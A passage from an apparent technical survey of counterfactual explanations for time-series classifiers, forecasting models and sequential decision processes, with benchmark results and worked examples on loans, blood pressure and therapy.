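| Method | Failures out of 100 | Confidence compared with the original | Values left unchanged | Summed absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSEvo | 10 | −0.37 / −0.45 | 85% / 67% | 9.5 / 20.1 |
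| Native Guide | 28 | −0.22 / −0.29 | 64% / 51% | 16.9 / 19.7 |
| AB-CF | 40 | −0.19 / −0.19 | 67% / 31% | 17.3 / 38.2 |
| CoMTE | 10 | +0.05 / −0.01 | 0% / 0% | 44.0 / 40.7 |

With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5. TSEvo's counterfactuals for class 0 lost 0.45 on average from a starting point of at most 1, so their average confidence must have been between 0.50 and 0.55, which means they were barely valid to begin with.

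CoMTE was stable because it swaps whole channels and ECG200 has only one, so it replaced the entire heartbeat with a real one from the other class. The replacement gives a confident prediction, but Chukwu and colleagues point out that it may not be a meaningful or personal explanation.

Failures were also common on ECG5000, where AB-CF failed 37 times, Native Guide 10 times, and CoMTE and TSEvo 5 times each. On Epilepsy, AB-CF failed 9 times and CoMTE and TSEvo 3 times each. Native Guide does not handle data with several channels. No method failed on TwoLeadECG. Native Guide's failures are surprising because it can always fall back on its neighbour from the other class, so they may come from the software or its settings.

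#### The two directions of change

Nearness to the decision boundary cannot fully explain these results. If the boundary were straight, symmetric noise would leave any valid point valid at least half of the time, but validity fell below 0.4. The counterfactuals may sit in small pockets surrounded by the other class, or noise may push this classifier towards class 1 regardless of the input.

The confidence figures fit the second explanation. At a noise level of 0.2, TSEvo's counterfactuals for class 1 gained 0.08 in confidence, while those for class 0 lost 0.11. Only 28 of TSEvo's 90 valid counterfactuals were for class 1. If strong noise made the classifier assign every series to class 1, validity would be 31% for the counterfactuals and 69% for their originals, close to what the experiment found. The same calculation for Native Guide gives 36% and 64%. This would also explain why CoMTE's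 counterfactuals, which are real heartbeats, were less stable than the originals. The explanation remains a conjecture, because Chukwu and colleagues break down results by direction only for confidence at the 0.2 level.

They treat the difference between the directions as a question of fairness. People who start in one class may get less stable counterfactuals and face larger changes than people who start in the other. With AB-CF, the average change towards class 0 was more than twice as large as the change towards class 1, a difference that an average over all cases hides.

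### Errors that Gaussian noise leaves out

The noise in this experiment is independent at every time point, so much of it cancels out in a model that averages over time. Many real errors do not cancel because they persist from one time point to the next. For example, a badly placed electrode can distort an entire recording, and a bank may record the same standing charge wrongly every month. If the £500 error in the card example were the same in all four months, a borrower with a mean balance of £8,750 would have a 69% chance of approval instead of 84%.

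Chukwu and colleagues also use the noise to represent people who carry out a recommendation imprecisely. But an error in an action carries over to later months, whereas noise added to a record does not. If the borrower overspends by £500 in month 1, her mean balance over the four months rises by £369, but a £500 recording error in that month raises it by only £125. A test of imperfect execution would have to add noise to the action and then recalculate the record.

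Separate tests would have to cover events that happen too early or too late, missing stretches of data, and drift in the model or the person over months or years.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes another test, which adds noise only at randomly chosen time points. Validity again fell for every method as the share of noisy points grew. The paper's own method, which confines changes to the parts of the series that matter most for the prediction, kept validity above 0.8 on both test datasets when half of the points were noisy. CoMTE was about as stable but changed far more values. A method can therefore be stable without replacing most of the series.

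### An earlier benchmark with redesigned measures

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* (Kan, Rezaei and Liu, 2024) had already found signs of the same fragility. It compared six methods on 20 single-channel and 10 multichannel datasets, using three types of neural network. The methods were Native Guide, CoMTE, TSEvo, SETS, the optimisation method of Wachter and colleagues, and a baseline that returns the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged.

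Kan and colleagues first redesigned some of the measures. In one GunPoint example, the optimisation had changed all 150 values, but only two of the changes were large enough to see in a plot. They therefore count a value as changed only if it moves by at least 0.25% of the range of the original series, roughly the smallest difference visible in a standard figure. They apply the same threshold when counting segments, and ignore short gaps within a segment.

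A related measure, sensitivity, involves restoring the original value wherever a change is too small to see, then running the classifier again. If the prediction switches back, a plot of the counterfactual is misleading because the visible changes alone do not produce the new class. In one of TSEvo's counterfactuals, the prediction depended on an invisible change at a single time point.

The plausibility measure compares series by their values in the classifier's last layer. It divides the distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training series by the usual distance between training series and their neighbours. This avoids training an autoencoder on a small dataset. However, the measure relies on the classifier being examined, so an unrealistic series that fools the classifier might also score as plausible.

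No method did best on everything. The table gives the main results for data with one channel.

| Criterion | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Summed and Euclidean distance | Optimisation | Neighbour, SETS |
| Few visible changes | Optimisation, TSEvo | SETS |
| Few segments | Native Guide, neighbour | Optimisation, TSEvo |
| No reliance on invisible changes | Neighbour, SETS | Optimisation, TSEvo |
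| Plausibility | Neighbour, Native Guide | TSEvo |

Some rankings depended on the network. On the simplest of the three, replacing the entire series with the neighbour gave the smallest maximum change at a single point, so the other methods had introduced larger jumps. On data with several channels, CoMTE always succeeded and its results were plausible, but they were far from the originals. SETS's results were the closest, probably only because it succeeded in few cases and made limited changes. Kan and colleagues left the optimisation out of this comparison because it timed out on 6 of the 13 datasets they had originally chosen.

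Hourly pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown, where the task is to tell weekdays from weekends, illustrate these differences. For one series, Native Guide replaced the counts from midnight to 4 a.m., which makes it clear that more people are out on weekend nights. The optimisation made a smaller change, adding a sudden peak at 7 p.m. that was higher than any count at that hour in the training data, but a reader learns little from it about weekends.

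Kan and colleagues suspect that the optimisation and TSEvo stop close to the decision boundary, while methods that copy from real series go further past it. TSEvo's low confidence in the later noise experiment supports this, as does a test in which they trained a second network with the same design but different random starting weights. Both networks were more than 90% accurate on the four datasets used. The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals that were also valid for the second network.

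| Method | GunPoint | PowerCons | Strawberry | Wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| SETS | 88% | 67% | 64% | 99.7% |
| Native Guide | 82% | 57% | 71% | 87% |
| TSEvo | 58% | 24% | 47% | 80% |
| Optimisation | 56% | 7% | 31% | 68% |

The neighbour's near-perfect result is unsurprising, because both networks were trained on that series. But on PowerCons, 93% of the counterfactuals found by optimisation worked only for the network used to generate them. If a lender retrained an equally accurate model on the same data, it could refuse someone who had followed such a counterfactual.

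### The CFTS library

To make such comparisons easier, Schlegel and Seidl published an open-source library, CFTS, with their survey. It contains more than twenty methods with a common interface and a shared evaluation program. The evaluation measures fall into six groups: validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, diversity among several counterfactuals for the same series, and stability under small changes to the input.

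Another requirement is stability, in the sense that nearly identical people should receive similar explanations. In a separate benchmark, Höllig found that on single-channel data, methods that produce example series were more sensitive to small input changes than methods that disturb the input and score the importance of each time point.

The library makes it easier to measure such properties consistently across methods. The survey itself compares six families of methods qualitatively, rating their validity, temporal coherence, sparsity, realism and computing requirements based on published results and the researchers' judgement. It does not rate stability.

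Some of the survey's ratings conflict with the measurements of Kan and colleagues. The survey rates optimisation methods low for sparsity because, in its experiments, unconstrained optimisation changed more than 70% of time points, although by very small amounts. Kan and colleagues ignore changes too small to see and rank optimisation first. The survey also rates the computing demands of optimisation methods as low, despite the timeouts on data with several channels. It rates the realism of evolutionary methods as medium to high, but TSEvo did poorly on plausibility with all three networks. Both sources may be right, since the families are broad and implementations differ, but a label such as "sparse" means little without the exact measure.

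### Checking counterfactuals against causal equations

None of the six groups of measures checks whether a counterfactual obeys the causal relations in the data. Höllig proposes two scores for this, which require data with a known structural causal model.

The first measure, semantic meaningful output, is the share of counterfactuals for which the causal model gives the same outcome as the classifier. For example, a classifier might predict a high risk that a machine will fail, but a low risk if its last maintenance had been 100 hours ago instead of 2,000. The counterfactual passes if the causal equations also give a low risk after this change. It fails if they still give a high risk, because the change has then altered only the classifier's prediction.

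The second score, semantic meaningful relations, is the share of causal equations that hold in the changed record. Write $e$ for one of $n$ counterfactuals, $e_i$ for the value of its variable $i$ out of $m$, $g_i$ for the equation of that variable, $\mathrm{pa}_i(e)$ for the values of its direct causes and $u_i$ for its noise term. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,e_i = g_i(\mathrm{pa}_i(e),\,u_i)\,\big],$$

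where the bracket counts as 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. If a counterfactual halves the machine's operating hours but leaves its age and its hours of use per day alone, the equation for operating hours no longer holds.

The benchmark has six datasets. Three are simulated, with three variables each and linear, non-linear or non-additive equations. The others, with 7 to 11 variables, imitate data on credit, nutrition and survival, and economic growth in China. Höllig tested nine methods for tabular data, attempting 250 counterfactuals for each usable combination of method, classifier and dataset, or 23,750 in all. Of these, 71% were valid. Of the valid counterfactuals, 71% had the right outcome under the causal model, but only 30% both had the right outcome and satisfied every equation.

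The causal method of Karimi and colleagues served as a check on the scores. It agreed with the causal model's outcome almost every time and satisfied all equations on two of the simulated datasets, but it was too slow for the larger ones. The optimisation of Wachter and colleagues, which treats features as independent, scored very low on relations. The three autoencoder methods often got the outcome right, but two broke most relations. The third, C-CHVAE, which samples near a point in the latent space, had the most consistent relation scores among the methods that ran on every dataset. Two methods for decision trees did well on relations but less well on outcomes. All methods scored poorly on relations for the economic data.

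These results are for tabular data, and Höllig leaves time series to future work. But the relation score is easy to calculate for the card balance, where each month's balance should equal 0.8 times the previous month's balance, plus 2.

| Balances in thousands of pounds | Equations that hold | Score | Total size of pushes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 10, 10 | Months 1 and 4 | 50% | 7.2 |
| 10, 6, 6.8, 7.44 | Months 1, 3 and 4 | 75% | 4 |
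| 9, 9, 9, 9 | None | 0% | 1.6 |

The score is correctly higher for the second record, which follows from a single action, than for the first. The second record still scores below 100% because the action breaks the equation for month 2. For a similar reason, the causal method satisfied only about two of the three equations on the non-additive dataset. The third record has the lowest score even though it requires the least action, because the score treats a deviation of £200 the same as one of £4,000. Calculating the size of the actions needed would be more useful for recourse.

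### Explanations of mental-health reports

In *ecological momentary assessment*, people repeatedly report their mood, activities or symptoms during daily life. In *Evaluating the Quality of Counterfactual Explanations in Multivariate Time-Series*, Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues (2025) generate counterfactuals for moments when a person's mental health got worse and propose assessing them at three levels. For each explanation, they look at which features changed, how far it is from the original and how confident the model is. For each moment, they cluster the alternative explanations to see how diverse they are. For each person, they track how the explanations change over time.

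The second and third levels can reveal problems that an average over single explanations would miss. Twenty counterfactuals for one evening might all be variations on "sleep more", leaving the patient only one real option. Or the explanations might suggest more social contact on Monday and less on Tuesday, even though the reports for both days were almost the same. This evaluation helps researchers sort through many explanations, but it cannot establish that a suggested change would have prevented the deterioration. That depends on what causes what in the patient's life and on what the patient can act on.

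### Rankings depend on the purpose

One objection is that fragility under noise does not make an explanation defective. The statement that a mean balance of £9,000 would have been enough is true even if a small recording error would have led to a refusal. Kan and colleagues even recommend optimisation methods, whose results indicate where the boundary lies, for finding misleading features that a classifier has learned. They recommend methods that copy from real series for explanations that people can interpret.

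The objection is much weaker for recourse, because someone who spends months reaching a target needs the result to hold despite an ordinary error. Höllig similarly recommends accepting larger changes in exchange for causal coherence when an explanation is for a person affected by a decision, and accepting weaker coherence when it is for a developer looking for faults in a model. Chukwu and colleagues question whether counterfactual explanations suit recourse at all. They cite research suggesting that, when a person has attributes the system does not know about, counterfactuals may help little more than a plain list of reasons for the refusal.

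A safety margin, such as the higher probability threshold in CONFETTI, is one possible compromise. But stability still needs a separate test, because a neural network that is confident about one input can be much less confident about a slightly different one.

No single criterion can identify a good method, because a trivial method can score very well on proximity by returning the original almost unchanged, or on stability by returning somebody else's record. Setting minimum requirements is safer than averaging ranks, but it may be that no method meets them all. On ECG200, for example, a cardiologist might want counterfactuals for class 0 that leave at least half of the heartbeat unchanged and have an average confidence within 0.1 of the original's. Native Guide and TSEvo meet the first requirement and CoMTE meets the second, but none of the four methods meets both.

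## Changing a forecast

A forecasting model predicts future values of a quantity rather than a class, such as sales over the next 12 days. The user therefore has to specify which values would be acceptable, usually as a range for each future step, and these ranges form a band that the forecast should stay inside. A counterfactual can be partly valid, for example when its forecast is inside the band for only nine of the 12 days.

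The inputs also differ, because most forecasting models predict a quantity from its own past values. A counterfactual may therefore change past values of the same quantity the user wants to influence. Some models also use outside variables. A person may control some of these, such as a price or a dose, but not others, such as the weather.

### Two ways to raise the same forecast

Suppose $y$ is a patient's blood pressure, measured from its usual level, and $p$ is the hourly dose of a drug that raises it. A model forecasts

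$$y_{t+1} = 0.7\,y_t + 0.5\,p_t.$$

To raise the next forecast by 1, one can edit $y_t$ by $1/0.7 = 1.43$ or raise $p_t$ by $1/0.5 = 2$. The edit changes a reading that the nurse has already taken, while the doctor can still choose the dose. Applying the equation twice gives the forecast for two hours ahead:

$$y_{t+2} = 0.49\,y_t + 0.35\,p_t + 0.5\,p_{t+1}.$$

| Change | Size needed to raise the two-hour forecast by 1 |
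|---|---|
| Edit to $y_t$ | 2.04 |
| Higher dose in the first hour only | 2.86 |
| Higher dose in the second hour only | 2.00 |
| Higher dose in both hours | 1.18 each |

Requiring the forecasts to rise by an amount within a band can rule out every edit to $y_t$. If both forecasts should rise by at least 1 and at most 1.2, $y_t$ must rise by 2.04 to raise the second forecast by 1, but this raises the first forecast by 1.43, which is above the limit. The doctor can keep both rises within the band by raising the dose by 2 in the first hour and by 0.6 in the second, which raises each forecast by exactly 1.

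### ForecastCF: a new history

Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, introduced an early method for this problem, ForecastCF. It changes the recent history $x'$ of a single series until every forecast $f_j(x')$ lies between a lower bound $\alpha_j$ and an upper bound $\beta_j$. In effect, it minimises

$$\sum_j v_j\left[(f_j(x') - \alpha_j)^2 + (f_j(x') - \beta_j)^2\right],$$

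where $v_j$ is 1 if forecast $j$ is outside its range and 0 if it is inside. The search starts from the recorded history, follows the gradient for up to 100 rounds and stops once all forecasts are inside. No term penalises changes to the history. They stay small only because the search starts at the original and stops at the first success, which probably leaves many forecasts close to the edge of the band.

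The tests covered four neural networks and six datasets, including cash withdrawals, share prices and the blood pressure of 1,035 heart patients. The two baselines were BaseNN, which retrieved a training series whose continuation was close to the band, and BaseShift, which multiplied the whole history by the desired percentage change. ForecastCF had the highest share of forecast steps inside the band in all 24 combinations of network and dataset. On the blood pressure data, its share was 89% to 94%, compared with 48% to 67% for BaseNN and 38% to 55% for BaseShift.

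Some of the tasks were easy. For one network forecasting cash withdrawals, ForecastCF left 98% of the history unchanged and still put 99.5% of the forecast steps inside the band, so most of the original forecasts must have been inside it or very close to it.

ForecastCF edits the past values behind a forecast and has no controllable input to change. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the result actionable. In their example, a shop wants its sales forecast to rise, and the counterfactual has lower sales early in the past two weeks and higher sales later. They suggest that such changes could be "imposed by external interventions", with higher prices in the first week and a marketing campaign in the second, but both weeks are already over. Deterring customers first would also be doubtful advice for the next two weeks. The counterfactual may raise the forecast simply because the model predicts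 further growth when past sales rise more steeply. Wang and colleagues leave external variables to future work.

### Kinjo: changing outside variables

Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, takes up that task. The model predicts $y$ from its own past and from outside variables $p$, and the search changes only the outside variables in the last $q$ steps. It minimises

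$$\sum_{t=T-q}^{T} w_t\,(\bar{y}_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda\, d(p', p),$$

where $\bar{y}_t$ is the desired value, $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted one, $w_t$ the importance of step $t$ and $d$ the distance between the changed and original outside variables. The method feeds each new prediction of $y$ into the next one, so an early change in $p$ also affects later values through $y$.

As in the first loan example, the weight $\lambda$ affects how close the result comes to the target, but here it multiplies the distance $d$, so a higher value leaves the result further from the target. In the blood pressure example, suppose the aim is to raise the two-hour forecast by 1 and $d$ is the sum of the squared dose changes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best dose increases are 0.74 and 1.06, which raise the forecast by 0.79. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 0.26 and 0.36, which raise it by 0.27. In one of Kinjo's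 simulations, the target for the last step was 2 and the result missed it by about 0.46.

The first simulation used the equation $y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.2\,p_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,p_{2,t-1}$ plus noise. Kinjo derives the exact best solution for this equation, and the numerical search came close to it. Averaged over the whole series, the recommended change to $p_2$ was 1.72 in the last step, 1.00 one step earlier and 0.58 before that. Each step back multiplies the change by about 0.58, close to the true carry-over of 0.6 from $y_{t-1}$ to $y_t$. These tests compare settings and search procedures, but include no other counterfactual method.

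The real data were 61 months of Google searches in Japanese for sake, Japanese cuisine and hot pot. Changing the searches for cuisine and hot pot brought the predicted searches for sake up to the target. Kinjo interprets this to mean that making Japanese cuisine more available would increase sake sales in the long term, and that hot pot would do so quickly. The data don't include sales or availability, and searches for sake and hot pot follow a similar seasonal pattern. If cold weather drives both, promoting hot pot in July may not increase sake sales.

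Kinjo's method changes inputs that someone may control, and users can exclude those that nobody controls. It models how the inputs affect the forecast quantity over time, but not how they affect one another. If a shop cuts a price and then has less money for advertising, the method leaves advertising unchanged. The main version also changes values from past months to investigate why the series missed a target. Planning ahead requires a baseline for the future values of outside variables, and Kinjo suggests using their latest values, a recent average or a forecast.

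### ConTex: one function for every series

Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, return to editing the history, but train one network to do it for all series. The network takes the history $x$, the current forecast and a description of the desired band. It returns a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each past time point, and a strength $s$, and the counterfactual is

$$x' = x + m \odot s,$$

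where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A mask of $(0, 0, 0.9)$ and a strength of $(1, -2, 3)$, for example, change only the last value, by 2.7. Training penalises forecasts far from the middle of the band, forecast steps outside it, large changes, and masks that spread over many time points or take values between 0 and 1.

Voets and colleagues tested ConTex on cash withdrawals, electricity use, tourism and the mixed M4 collection, using four forecasting models on each. The first results column in the table averages all 16 combinations of dataset and model. The other columns are for cash withdrawals with the N-HiTS model, the combination they used to tune the network's design.

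| Method | Steps inside the band, average | Steps inside the band | Values unchanged | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastCF | 61% | 52% | 37% | 4.1 |
| BaseShift | 78% | 65% | 3% | 13.0 |
| BaseNN | 89% | 91% | 4% | 14.6 |
| ConTex | 91% | 97% | 45% | 16.0 |

ConTex reaches the band far more often than ForecastCF and usually changes fewer values, but it changes them by more. In this example, the history it generates is even further from the original than the one BaseNN retrieves. ConTex takes 0.007 seconds per series, whereas ForecastCF takes 16 to 108 seconds on average, depending on the target. Voets and colleagues report that ConTex reduces computation by a factor of at least 12 to 36 when training is included.

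ForecastCF's results are much worse here than in the original paper, where at least 99.5% of its steps on the cash withdrawals were inside the band. The choice of targets is one likely reason. Wang and colleagues started each band at the series' own median, while Voets and colleagues set the bands in advance from the distribution of all forecasts, so a series could start far from its target. The forecasting models also differed.

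The changes that Voets and colleagues call interventions are edits to past values. The network has no controllable input, and no term in its training requires the new history to be realistic. The mask tends to favour recent time points, so an operator can learn from it what the forecast depends on most, but not how to reduce demand.

### Changing inputs that are still to come

Meyer (2025), in *Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks*, considers such edits impractical in medicine. Meyer's method first forecasts a diabetes patient's glucose, insulin, food and exercise, then changes only the future values of the last three. It keeps each value within a plausible range and uses penalties to favour sequences close to real ones and changes at times when the patient could act. With a recurrent neural network (a GRU), the new glucose forecasts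 stayed within the clinical limits 78% of the time on one set of patient data, and the inputs changed by 1.5% on average.

*Navigating Time's Possibilities* (Zuin and Veloso, 2026) searches more broadly by letting all the inputs vary. It forecasts a range of plausible paths for each variable in a food factory's vacuum system and uses a genetic algorithm to look for a combination that brings the pressure to a desired value 30 seconds later. The algorithm found an acceptable combination in 28 of 30 runs. Unlike Kinjo's method, this one lets the forecast for one variable depend on others. But the links come from Granger tests, which check only whether one variable's past improves the prediction of another. The engineers therefore get a favourable scenario and still have to work out which parts of it they can bring about.

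### What a model of correlations can support

A forecasting model that has learned only correlations can still be used for plans that don't change the system it forecasts. For example, a shop can use one to decide how much stock to order, as long as prices keep following the same pattern. A counterfactual for such a model also correctly describes what the model would have predicted from a different record. But the shop can't use either the forecast or the counterfactual to predict what will happen if it sets a different price.

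Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, write the two quantities as $\mathbb{E}[q \mid p, x]$, the average sales $q$ that accompanied price $p$ and other inputs $x$ in the data, and $\mathbb{E}[q \mid \mathrm{do}(p), x]$, the average sales if the shop sets the price to $p$. They differ when past prices responded to something unrecorded that also affected sales. Let $\xi$ be unrecorded demand, let $\beta$ be the true effect of the price, and suppose the shop cuts its price when demand is high:

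$$\log q = \beta \log p + \xi + \varepsilon, \qquad \log p = -\delta\,\xi + \nu.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are noise. A model fitted to these data learns the slope

$$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log p)}.$$

With $\beta = -2$, $\delta = 0.5$, $\mathrm{Var}(\xi) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\log p) = 0.5$, the slope is −3. If the shop wants 10% more sales, the model recommends a price cut of 3.1%. That cut would actually raise sales by 6.6%, and reaching 10% would take a cut of 4.7%.

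The learned effect can even have the wrong sign. Rail operators charge more when they expect high demand. *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer, 2024) found that one accurate forecasting model predicted more demand after a price increase for 13% of the trains in the test data, and another did so for 28%. For those trains, a counterfactual search for higher demand would recommend raising the price.

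Such a mistake is dangerous in diabetes care. Insulin lowers glucose, but insulin pumps deliver more of it when glucose is high or rising. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) used a simulator to create pairs of episodes with the same history and meals but different future insulin. When the background insulin changed, several forecasting models predicted the wrong direction of change in glucose in more than 90% of cases. One model, DLinear, predicts each channel separately, so changing the insulin cannot alter its glucose forecast.

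In *PMB-NN* (2026), a GRU responded in the right direction to the largest correction dose of insulin in a median of 11% of cases. A network combined with a physiological model reached 85%, and the physiological model alone reached 100% because its equation fixes the direction. Meyer's GRU was trained differently and may respond better, but the 78% adherence doesn't show whether it does, because that figure relies on the GRU's own forecasts.

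The same problem affects edits to past values of the quantity being forecast. In the blood pressure example, the weight of 0.7 might mean that a rise in one hour carries over to the next, or that a lasting illness keeps both readings low. The forecast would be equally accurate in either case, but in the second, a drug that raises the pressure for one hour would not change the next hour's pressure.

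Hong and colleagues simulated prices that responded to hidden demand. More data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effects of price changes. If the shop cannot experiment with its prices, an instrument may help it estimate these effects. An instrument is a variable, such as a supplier's cost, that is unrelated to hidden demand and affects sales only through the price.

Hong and colleagues first predicted the price from the instrument and the other inputs, and then gave the forecasting model the part of the price that this prediction left unexplained. For one model, TabPFN, this reduced the error in predicted price effects from 9.4% to 5.2%. Adding the instrument directly as another input raised the error to 19.3%, which is worse than predicting no effect (14.4%), even though the sales forecasts became more accurate. Someone who chose between these versions by forecast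 accuracy alone could therefore pick one that predicts price effects less accurately.

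## Past actions that could have led to a better outcome

When a doctor treats a patient over many days, the record contains the doctor's actions as well as the patient's condition. A counterfactual explanation can then change only the actions and let the condition at each later step follow from them. The size of the change is the number of actions that differ. For the borrower with the card balance, spending less in month 1 counts as one changed action, although it lowers four recorded balances.

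Researchers usually model such a history as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the process is in a state $s_t$, someone takes an action $a_t$, and the process moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Each step earns a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the outcome of an episode with $T$ steps is the sum of its rewards. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask what would have given one particular episode the best outcome if at most $k$ actions had been different:

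$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(s'_t, a'_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[a'_t \neq a_t] \le k.$$

Here $a'_t$ are the new actions and $s'_t$ the resulting states. Ordinary planning looks for actions that do well on average, but this problem concerns a single patient on particular days, including whatever good or bad luck the patient had then.

### Keeping the luck of the episode

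To replay an episode, one infers the noise term of each step from the observed transition (abduction), changes some actions and runs the process forward with the same noise. This requires an equation for the next state, because transition probabilities alone do not show how the noise works. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max model, which comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. For every possible next state $j$, the model draws a random number $G_j$ from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail. The process then moves to the state with the highest total:

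$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \{\log P(j \mid s_t, a_t) + G_j\}.$$

This procedure reproduces any set of transition probabilities exactly. In a replay, the numbers $G_j$ stay the same and only the probabilities change.

The model has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose state $i$ occurred, and a different action would change the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. Then state $j$ cannot take the place of $i$ in the replay if

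$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}.$$

The new action adds $\log(p'/p)$ to each total. Since $i$ already had the higher total, $j$ can overtake it only if $j$ gains more.

### Two therapy sessions by hand

Suppose a patient with severe symptoms has two therapy sessions, and the therapist chooses theme A both times. The symptoms are still severe after each session. The score is the number of sessions after which symptoms are mild, so it is 0.

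With only two states, the Gumbel-Max model is equivalent to drawing one hidden number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each session. Symptoms are mild if that number is below the probability of mild symptoms. When symptoms are severe, theme A has a 0.2 chance of leading to mild symptoms. It failed twice, so both hidden numbers are at least 0.2. Theme B works for numbers below 0.5, which make up 0.3 of the remaining 0.8, so its chance of working in a session where A failed is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

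| Symptoms before the session | Theme | Chance of mild symptoms, new patient | Chance of mild symptoms, replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Severe | B | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Mild | A | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Mild | B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues find the best changes by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the episode and works backwards. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the best expected reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left, and let $\tilde P$ be the replay probabilities of the step in question. At each step one either keeps the observed action $a$ or spends a change on another action $b$:

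$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\; \max_{b \ne a}\Big[R(s,b) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,b)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The example works the same way, except that it counts the reward after the session. With one session left, a patient with mild symptoms should get theme A, for an expected score of 0.75. A patient with severe symptoms has an expected score of 0.375 if the therapist can still change a session and 0 otherwise. If the therapist may change only one session, changing the first gives an expected score of $0.375 \times (1 + 0.75) = 0.66$, while saving the change for the second gives 0.375.

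With two changes, the best score is $0.375 \times 1.75 + 0.625 \times 0.375 = 0.89$. It comes from starting with B, then using A if the symptoms have become mild and B again if they have not. Because the replay is uncertain, the solution is a policy, a rule that chooses each action according to the state reached. Sampling possible replays under this policy gives specific action sequences, which may differ between samples.

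For a new patient, B followed by A would give an expected score of 1.0. The estimate for this patient is only 0.66 because two failures are evidence of unfavourable conditions.

If there are $n$ states and $m$ actions, the algorithm runs in $O(n^2mTk)$ time, because for each state, step and number of changes it compares $m$ actions and averages over $n$ next states. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, $n^2mTk$ is 16,500. Trying every sequence with exactly three changes would take far longer, because there are 1.14 million of them.

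### Depression therapy

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial on depression. Each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms, graded on five levels using a questionnaire. The action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from a list of 11. The reward ranged from 1 for the most severe level to 5 for the mildest.

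Changing up to three themes improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for 20% of the patients. For a patient who averages 3 points over 20 sessions, or 60 in total, a 3% gain is 1.8 points, slightly less than one level of improvement in each of two sessions. Allowing more changes added little. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect. But there may also be too little data to show which themes work best. Even 1,460 sessions, the most that 73 patients could have attended, would give an average of only 27 for each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme.

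The expected gain for one patient was 9.5%. The suggested changes were concentrated in three sessions, the earliest when the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The policy consistently replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychologist involved in the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe.

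All of these gains are estimates from a model, and nobody observed the alternative outcomes. The same fitted model generates the replays and calculates their rewards. The policy can also always repeat the original themes, so the best policy's expected outcome can never be lower than the real outcome. The psychologist's opinion is useful outside evidence, but it concerns one recommendation for one patient.

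### Continuous states

Blood pressure and heart rate do not naturally fall into five levels. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore use bijective models, in which exactly one noise value leads from a given state and action to each possible next state. The observed transition then reveals the noise exactly, as it did for the card balance, and the replay is deterministic:

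$$s' = g\big(s, a, g^{-1}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $g$ is the equation for the next state, and $g^{-1}$ recovers the noise from the observed states and actions. The solution is now a single sequence of actions instead of a policy.

Finding the best sequence is nevertheless harder with continuous states, because almost every action sequence can lead to a different state. With a few discrete states, many sequences lead to the same state, and dynamic programming handles them together. Like CoMTE's choice of channels, the continuous problem is NP-hard. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove this by a reduction from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

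In a simplified version, the noise terms are the numbers in the list, the state starts at 0, and each action either adds that step's number to the state or subtracts it. The only reward comes at the end and is minus the state's distance from 0. If every action may change, the best outcome is 0 exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the list 3, 1, 2, 2, adding the 3 and the 1 and subtracting both 2s gives 0.

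The method uses A* search, which builds sequences step by step. At each step, the search extends the sequence with the highest sum of the reward so far and an optimistic estimate of the reward still possible. If this estimate is never too low, the first complete sequence that the search selects is optimal.

The estimate relies on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast two similar states can move apart under the same action and noise. If their distance grows by a factor of at most $K$ per step, and the reward changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the best remaining rewards of the two states differ by at most $L_t$ times their distance, where

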